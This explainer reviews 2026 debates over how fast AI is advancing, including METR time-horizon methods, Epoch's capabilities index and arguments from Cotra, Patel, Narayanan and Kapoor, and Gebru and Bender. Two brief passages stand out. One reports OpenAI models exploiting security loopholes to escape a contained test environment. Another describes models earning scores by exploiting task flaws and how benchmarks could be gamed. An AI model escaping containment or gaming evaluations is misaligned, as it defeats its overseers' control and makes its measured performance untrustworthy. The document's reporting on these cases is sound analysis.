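Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a 1.7-fold faster pace could imply a far larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study. Better methods are only one source of effective compute, so doubling the overall pace of progress through methods alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and Cotra estimates an uplift of around 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

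Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the premise that only labour increased. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic did this. If it did, some of the acceleration would have come from computing power rather than AI labour.

Tadepalli also tests the reported uplift with a staffing choice much like the ones that define the milestones. If AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of them than give up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies they were working only about 1.3 times faster. These answers come from a different company,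 and people may be bad at imagining such a trade, but researchers at a company close to having a Superhuman AI Researcher should give answers far above 40%.

### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view three days after the November update. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

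Patel cites METR's study and the companies' growing use of their own models, but AI's progress in mathematics also strongly influenced him. In about three years, AI went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar reward. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies want training methods that produce measurably better models, whether or not anyone can explain why the methods work.

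Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many people had already identified attention, its central mechanism. Patel expects persistent systems with wide knowledge to find many such combinations of existing ideas. This is plausible where a small, cheap experiment gives a reliable result. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a company can afford few full-size training runs, so somebody needs research taste to choose which ideas to test at that scale.

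Cindy Wu objected that somebody must first define a metric worth improving, and that this is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good metrics already exist, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He concedes that data matters a great deal. A study he helped fund found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better architectures did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text generation, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

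That answer is less convincing for skills such as negotiating or running a business, where useful data may be slow to collect. Tadepalli argues more broadly that METR's study concerns only the automation of AI research, so it gives no new reason to expect the resulting AI to master everything else. Patel replies that GPT-6 is still narrow but does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year.

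People who take the view seriously still disagree about the odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gives it about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Comparing only their expected dates makes Kokotajlo and Erdil seem to disagree more about the next two years than they do.

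## The view that the gains are narrower or slower to matter than they appear

People who expect a longer wait than Kokotajlo or Patel have different reasons. Some argue that training mostly improves work a computer can check, so benchmark scores overstate general ability. Others think even very capable AI will change the economy only as fast as firms, laws and habits adapt. Still others say AI companies exaggerate. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and different evidence would count against each.

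### Training on what a computer can check

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks reinforcement learning works so well partly because the score often shows only whether an answer was right. He said this in a September podcast discussion, published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and 张 reports it in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. A model that learns by copying worked solutions has to match every word, including the many that don't matter. A right-or-wrong score picks out what matters, but work that needs judgement has no such score.

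Benchmarks could overstate progress if they include only tasks that a computer can check. Suppose such tasks make up 30% of a job, and a new model raises the success rate on them from 40% to 90%, but on the rest only from 20% to 30%. The benchmark would show a gain of 50 percentage points, while the gain across the whole job would be 22 points.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX project gives agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Reviewers also reject many human papers, so the result would be more informative if compared with papers by, for example, doctoral students given the same brief. It is still a direct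 test of open-ended work, because a research paper can't be checked against an answer key.

Some people who expect very fast progress share the worry. In the September discussion, Patel's guests had to name the most likely reason if no explosion of superintelligence had happened by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark but still fail to perform as well in the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then begins to seem dull after some use. He expected the cycle to repeat more often than people think, because models' weak judgement still holds them back in research and engineering. But he also thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work within three or four years.

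Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example was the origin of GPT. While DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games, Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text. The example weakens Patel's reply to Cindy Wu that AI research already has good metrics, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, because somebody first had to decide that this metric was worth pursuing.

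Benchmark scores may also overstate a model's usefulness because most tests start each task afresh, whereas an employee improves over months in a job. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He still thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude from GPT-6 that it can automate all white-collar work. A firm cannot easily fix this by continually training a model on the firm's work. According to O'Neill, a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier after hundreds of small updates from examples. Reinforcement learning does less damage but adds little new knowledge.

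The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that companies can automate any remaining skill by paying enough people for recordings of their work and adding those to the next training run. This argument has the same weakness as Shumer's argument about data, since recordings seldom show whether the expert chose well. Still, it suggests that the limit is a matter of cost and time rather than permanent, and AI companies can afford to pay many experts.

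If the argument is right, each generation of models should improve much more on checkable work than on work that only experts can grade. Similar gains on both would be strong evidence against it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, and if expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, that would also be strong evidence against the argument.

### AI as a normal technology

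*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow economic change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the word to reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, beyond human control. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July conference talk, Narayanan compares AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution and says "We're not AI skeptics".

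Their framework distinguishes methods, applications and adoption. Methods are technical advances, such as a more capable model. Applications are the products that developers build with them, such as a tool for reviewing contracts. Adoption is people and firms using those products and changing how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move, and most of the economic effect comes only with adoption.

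Electricity shows why the last stage can take so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how people worked, which took decades.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Making discovery a hundred times faster would save only about four more months. They then ask whether regulators could make testing faster too. They also cite self-driving cars, which still meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers.

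The thesis could hold even if models keep improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who found their view more convincing as a result might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model does not refute their view. theahura thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can, but that leaves out most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. For example, a machine that performed surgery as well as any surgeon would still need a regulator's approval, an insurer and willing patients.

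They now allow for one large exception. Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November he, Kapoor and Bommasani announced STABL, a nonprofit whose work will include measuring progress towards it. In October he was still comparing AI with earlier technologies, according to the description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

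The exception matters because an AI company can adopt its own models almost immediately. It doesn't need a regulator's permission to use an agent for research, and its staff already know the technology. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore little reason to doubt that AI could speed up AI research, though it is a much better reason to doubt that the rest of the economy would change at the same pace.

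New firms could also avoid some of the delay. An established insurer has to retrain staff and replace old systems, while a start-up can organise itself around AI from the first day and take the insurer's customers. Agents can also help with adoption, for example by connecting old databases to new tools. But neither start-ups nor agents remove legal limits or speed up clinical trials, so the argument for delay is strongest in regulated and physical industries and weakest in software.

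Narayanan claims that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, which later events could refute. The framework predicts that a new ability's main economic effects will come years after the ability itself, and later still where mistakes are dangerous. The framework would be wrong if hospitals, courts and banks reorganised themselves within a year or two of capable models arriving. A few more years of modest economic effects would fit it, but would not show that the models were weak.

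### Gebru and Bender on exaggerated claims

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue against AI companies' claims in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, which MIT Technology Review published on 22 September 2026. They discuss several announcements that the press had reported breathlessly. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. OpenAI disclosed a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI also each announced a mathematical breakthrough.

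Gebru and Bender argue that experts in the relevant fields who examined the claims found that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security and that the mathematics was less novel than it appeared. They also object to phrases such as "rogue model", which make a product sound powerful and shift responsibility for its behaviour away from the company that built it.

A piece from the University of Sydney supports their reading of the Hugging Face incident. It says that OpenAI's models were trying to solve a test and found security loopholes that let them out of the closed environment meant to contain them. It calls this a gross failure of governance by OpenAI, not a sign of emerging superintelligence. It seems right that OpenAI was responsible, but finding a loophole and getting out through it still takes some skill at hacking.

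On mathematics, the broadest form of their doubt was already hard to sustain when they published. Eleven days earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) had posted a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the field's highest honours. The signatories sharply criticised AI companies, and Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes growing alarm among mathematicians. Yet the signatories, who had the expertise to judge and no wish to flatter the companies, wrote that models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

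The narrower complaint about novelty had a real basis. theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on a mathematicians' social network, quotes Tristan Buckmaster on results about the equations of fluid flow. Buckmaster says he and a collaborator extended a programme by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa "with a great deal of help from LLMs", and he credits those two mathematicians with the ideas that made the approach possible. theHigherGeometer complains that OpenAI had not properly cited the recent work its own approach relied on.

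The proofs of October and November showed beyond reasonable doubt that AI can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but disputes continue over credit and over how much mathematicians can learn from such proofs. The length of the Riemann proof may matter less than it first seemed to. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A shorter proof is easier to study but may still be hard to understand.

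Other versions of the criticism never depended on the mathematics. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, gives the related example of a journalist who tried to go 48 hours without AI and found that he had to avoid email, because Gmail uses machine learning to filter spam. If a spam filter, a frontier model and an imagined superintelligence share one name, the usefulness of the first two can make the third sound closer than it is. Karpf accepts that present AI is real but calls its promised future vaporware, meaning products that companies advertise and never deliver. The proofs make that judgement look less safe, but they do not refute it.

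Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, not because it misdescribes AI. Since this objection is about hype's effects rather than its accuracy, no proof could answer it, but it also is not evidence about how fast AI is improving. Gebru was still making a similar case after the Yang–Mills result. Duran (2026) interviews her in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* and asks whether talk of superintelligence is a marketing scheme for gaining resources and power.

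If the argument is right about the pace of progress, companies' results should look weaker when outsiders check them. The autumn's major proofs held up, which is evidence against it. The argument is still a good reason to be cautious about claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

### How Erdil expects both rapid progress and a long wait

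Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In the debate that Patel published on 27 November, he says he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI could keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, until perhaps ten years of progress had happened in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that the gains would go that far, and gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. If the gains faded early, further progress would again depend on more chips and data, which take time to produce.

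If an explosion would bring full automation soon afterwards, the 20% chance and the 2040 date imply that full automation has roughly a 10% chance of arriving each year until the end of 2028, and about a 4% chance each year from then until 2040. He therefore thinks the fast route has a serious chance over the next two years, but expects a long wait if it fails.

Part of the wait also comes from requiring "full" automation. Suppose AI could already do half of all paid tasks, and the share it could not do halved every two years. That would be very fast progress, but AI would still take about 11 years to reach 99%, and the last 1% might include some of the hardest physical work.

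Erdil's forecast date seems to have moved at least five years closer in 19 months, though his earlier and later forecasts may not define the end point in the same way. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu put the date at 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). They also stressed that AI would need complementary innovations before it could transform the economy.

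He thinks that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Neither would contradict his date of 2040. Evidence that AI was speeding up its own development several-fold while chips and data stayed fixed would be much harder to reconcile with that date. METR's study of Anthropic does not provide that evidence if, as Tadepalli suspects, the company also gave its researchers more computing power.

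## How fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing

The time horizon of public frontier models is now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's time-horizon measurements underlie the AI Futures Project's early forecasts, and critics of such forecasts often attack those measurements first. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people have "posted and reposted to death" screenshots of METR's chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports that conclusion depends on what METR measures and how accurately.

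### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, describes typical tasks as implementing a function or training a classifier.

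METR then times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three engineers succeed in two, four and eight hours, the human time is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. An ordinary average would be four hours and 40 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest attempt.

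Next, METR connects the model to tools and runs it six times on each task. Software and staff look for runs in which the model earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and reviewers rescore those runs where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time. Nguyen and Fithian write it as

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β is the amount by which the left side falls each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon, H, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so H = 2^(α/β).

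Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.7. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.7 gives about two, which is the number of times four hours must be halved. The 80% horizon is therefore about one hour.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
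| 16 hours | 20% |

Ord's formula, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, would put the 80% horizon at about 1.3 hours. On METR's curve, the 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What the hours mean

A four-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a skilled person, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a four-hour task in an hour, or run all night and fail at something a person could do in 30 minutes. Shumer's four-hour absences from his computer therefore don't indicate his model's time horizon.

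A long list of short tasks doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Much of the Bun port was like this, because Sumner could divide the files among many copies of Claude. The port would have taken people years of work, but it doesn't show that the model had a time horizon of years.

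A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only with that last group. A user who learned to recognise the tasks it always completes could delegate those with far more confidence than the 50% figure suggests.

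METR times people who know little about the project beforehand, much like new hires or freelance contractors. Someone already familiar with the code would probably finish sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR adds that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

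### The trend from 2019 to late 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model it had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A doubling time of D months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/D) each year, which is about 3.3-fold for seven months and tenfold for 3.6 months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the first major revision, came out in January 2026. It enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, fixed or removed faulty tasks, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models, but the doubling time for recent models became shorter.

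| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR rounds 196 days to seven months, which is why the first row gives 3.6-fold growth rather than 3.3.)

The estimates changed between the two versions even though the models had not. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Raising the estimates for recent models and lowering them for old ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent change in pace comes from the choice of tasks. Even a widely quoted estimate could go out of date within weeks. AXRP's *David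 Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an early January interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, but by the end of the month METR had changed it to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Some models then became too capable for the new tasks to measure reliably. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) briefly tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on trend, but METR based that view partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

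The November report made time horizons measurable again. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

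A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the January estimates for models since 2023 and models since 2024. The November figure therefore confirms the fast recent pace but does not show that the pace increased again during 2026. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is almost five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months, although the two measurements used different tasks.

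Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, the old doubling time of seven months would lead to about 89 hours a year later, a little over two working weeks. The new doubling time of 3.6 months would lead to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Success rates on a particular kind of task rise more gradually. When β is 0.7, each doubling of the horizon roughly doubles the odds of success on tasks of any fixed length. A success rate of 20% would rise to 80% after four doublings, which would take about 14 months at the November pace, compared with 28 months at the original one.

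### How uncertain the longest horizons are

In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which amounts to over 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The interval is therefore too wide to tell whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

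The interval is so wide because METR's test set had few long tasks that the model couldn't solve. The set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon would perform differently mainly on tasks longer than most in the set.

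METR was also less sure how long the longest tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An expert can badly misjudge how long a day-long programming task takes, and that error changes the horizon even if METR measures the model's performance perfectly.

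Statistical choices matter more when so few tasks are informative. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that alternative curves would lower some 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise some 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

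The 80% horizon needs more caution than the 50% one. A curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit short and long tasks separately, so results on long tasks affect its prediction for short ones. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon could fall because the model got better at tasks it completes 20% of the time. In the earlier example, lowering β from 0.7 to 0.5 while keeping the 50% horizon at four hours would cut the 80% horizon from an hour to about 35 minutes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

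### Why the doubling time is more reliable

Most of these errors affect the horizon much more than they affect its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) treats human times as uncertain rather than exact, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR's method also leaves out failed human attempts, which can make hard tasks seem quicker than they are. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

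Multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the whole trend without changing how fast it doubles. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, a rise from one hour to 16 becomes a rise from two hours to 32, which is still four doublings.

If the error in human task times grows with the length of the task, it changes the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 in 16 months, a doubling every four months. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the 16-hour tasks would take the short-task group 32 hours, and the true doubling time would be 3.2 months. If experts had instead guessed twice the real time for the longest tasks, the horizon would have reached only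 eight hours, and the doubling time would be 5.3 months. METR can reduce this uncertainty by timing more people on long tasks, but not by running the models more often.

Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and by early 2025 the best models had passed half an hour. So some of the growth in those two years came from a range where longer tasks were hardly any harder. The growth since then is more impressive, because beyond 30 minutes longer tasks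 are harder for the models.

Training could also distort the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range where the original set had only 14 tasks. A developer who trained a model on similar tasks could raise its horizon without making it much better at other work. Learning to solve four more of the 14 would raise the success rate in that range by 29 percentage points. This would make the trend steeper because only newer models would benefit, whereas a constant error in human times would not.

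Horizons based on other tasks are also growing quickly, which is evidence against targeted training explaining most of the growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8. Its horizons are very different from METR's, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6. The number of hours depends on the tasks, while the rate of growth is easier to reproduce.

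In July 2025, METR had also estimated horizons in other fields, including self-driving and ordinary computer use. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the data for any one benchmark as noisy, but together they pointed to a similar trend. These comparisons make it unlikely that most of the growth came from companies preparing models for METR's own tasks. They do less to address the broader worry that companies train mainly on checkable work, because many of the other benchmarks also consist of it.

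### Extending the trend

These results are strong evidence that the length of checkable software tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially for several years, and recently by close to tenfold a year. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method does not build in this growth, because METR calculates each model's horizon without using the model's release date. The data are much weaker evidence about how long this pace will last.

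*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible trends to the January version of the data. All four match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR also compared curves for models released up to March 2025, and found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach an infinite horizon on a particular date. This is some evidence against very sharp acceleration before 2025, but it doesn't rule out the milder acceleration that the AI Futures Project assumes, or acceleration that began later.

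*METR Time Horizons*, a reply to the January update that put recent growth at about tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget many times over, but a large one can grow only about as fast as the company's total spending. The November doubling time shows no slowdown yet.

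Measuring any change will be expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost at more than a million dollars, not counting task design. With a slope of 0.7, models would complete 80% of those tasks once their 50% horizon reached about 126 hours. A horizon that started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length in eight months. METR would then need even longer tasks, and more people willing to spend a week or more on each.

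Cotra doubts that the measure will still make sense at those lengths. One person usually has to debug a failing test alone, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. But a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, and may work better that way. Very few tasks require one person to spend a year on steps that depend on each other, though Cotra suggests that a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture might. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as long merely because it contains a lot of work.

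If long projects could always be split cleanly into shorter tasks, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the tasks. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on, and dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so this approach could work for a surprisingly wide range of software projects.

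How soon AI could run a project therefore depends partly on how well the project divides into shorter tasks. Assuming the same slope and the November doubling time, models would reach 80% reliability on 80-hour tasks after about 13 months, and on tasks that take a full working year after about 29 months.

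## Whether progress has sped up

METR's time horizons have grown faster in recent years, but they come from one set of mostly software tasks. An index built from many benchmarks can show whether progress also sped up on other kinds of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years, which is too soon for a single benchmark to reveal a long-term change in pace. Its Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks into one scale.

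### How an index joins many benchmarks

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have taken different tests. It adds one number to the earlier formula for the chance P of a right answer:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The added number, a, is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

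If a is 1, the chances are still 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty, 88% for two units and 95% for three, so equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score. If a is 2, a model only has to be one unit above the difficulty to have an 88% chance.

Statisticians build an index by running this calculation backwards. Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both have a discrimination of 1. The old benchmark's difficulty must then be two units below the model's ability, and the new one's one unit above it. If a later model scores 73% on the new benchmark, its ability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and so two units above the earlier model's ability. Nobody has to test the later model on the old benchmark, where it would score about 98% and the result would reveal little.

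A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the available scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, proposes using the method to detect the kind of rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause.

The units of Epoch's scale are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

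### Epoch's test for acceleration

An early analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. But scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and a line with one bend will fit many datasets better than a straight line, even if the underlying rate of progress didn't change.

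Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, tested this more carefully. It covered four measures: the index itself, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from the programming benchmark WeirdML. A time horizon with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line on the logarithmic scale.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

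| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = k + mt | a constant pace |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and others | a possible jump, then a different constant pace |
| Bent line | one line, with at most one bend | a pace that changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | y = k + t(m + n ln t) | a pace that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = k + mt + nt² | a pace that rises by the same amount each year |
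| Power law | y = k + m(t + s)^p, with p above 1 | a pace that keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = k + m·e^(nt) | a pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = k + m/(s − t) | a score that becomes infinite on a particular date |

A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, whether or not it describes what is happening. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, compared the curve's predictions with the results of later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. Epoch chose in advance to compare the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. It squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1 and 7 points, for example, give 5 rather than the ordinary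 average of 4.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, and one of them filled in the gaps between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions. Epoch then checked whether dropping a few results would change which curve fit best, though it describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal statistical test.

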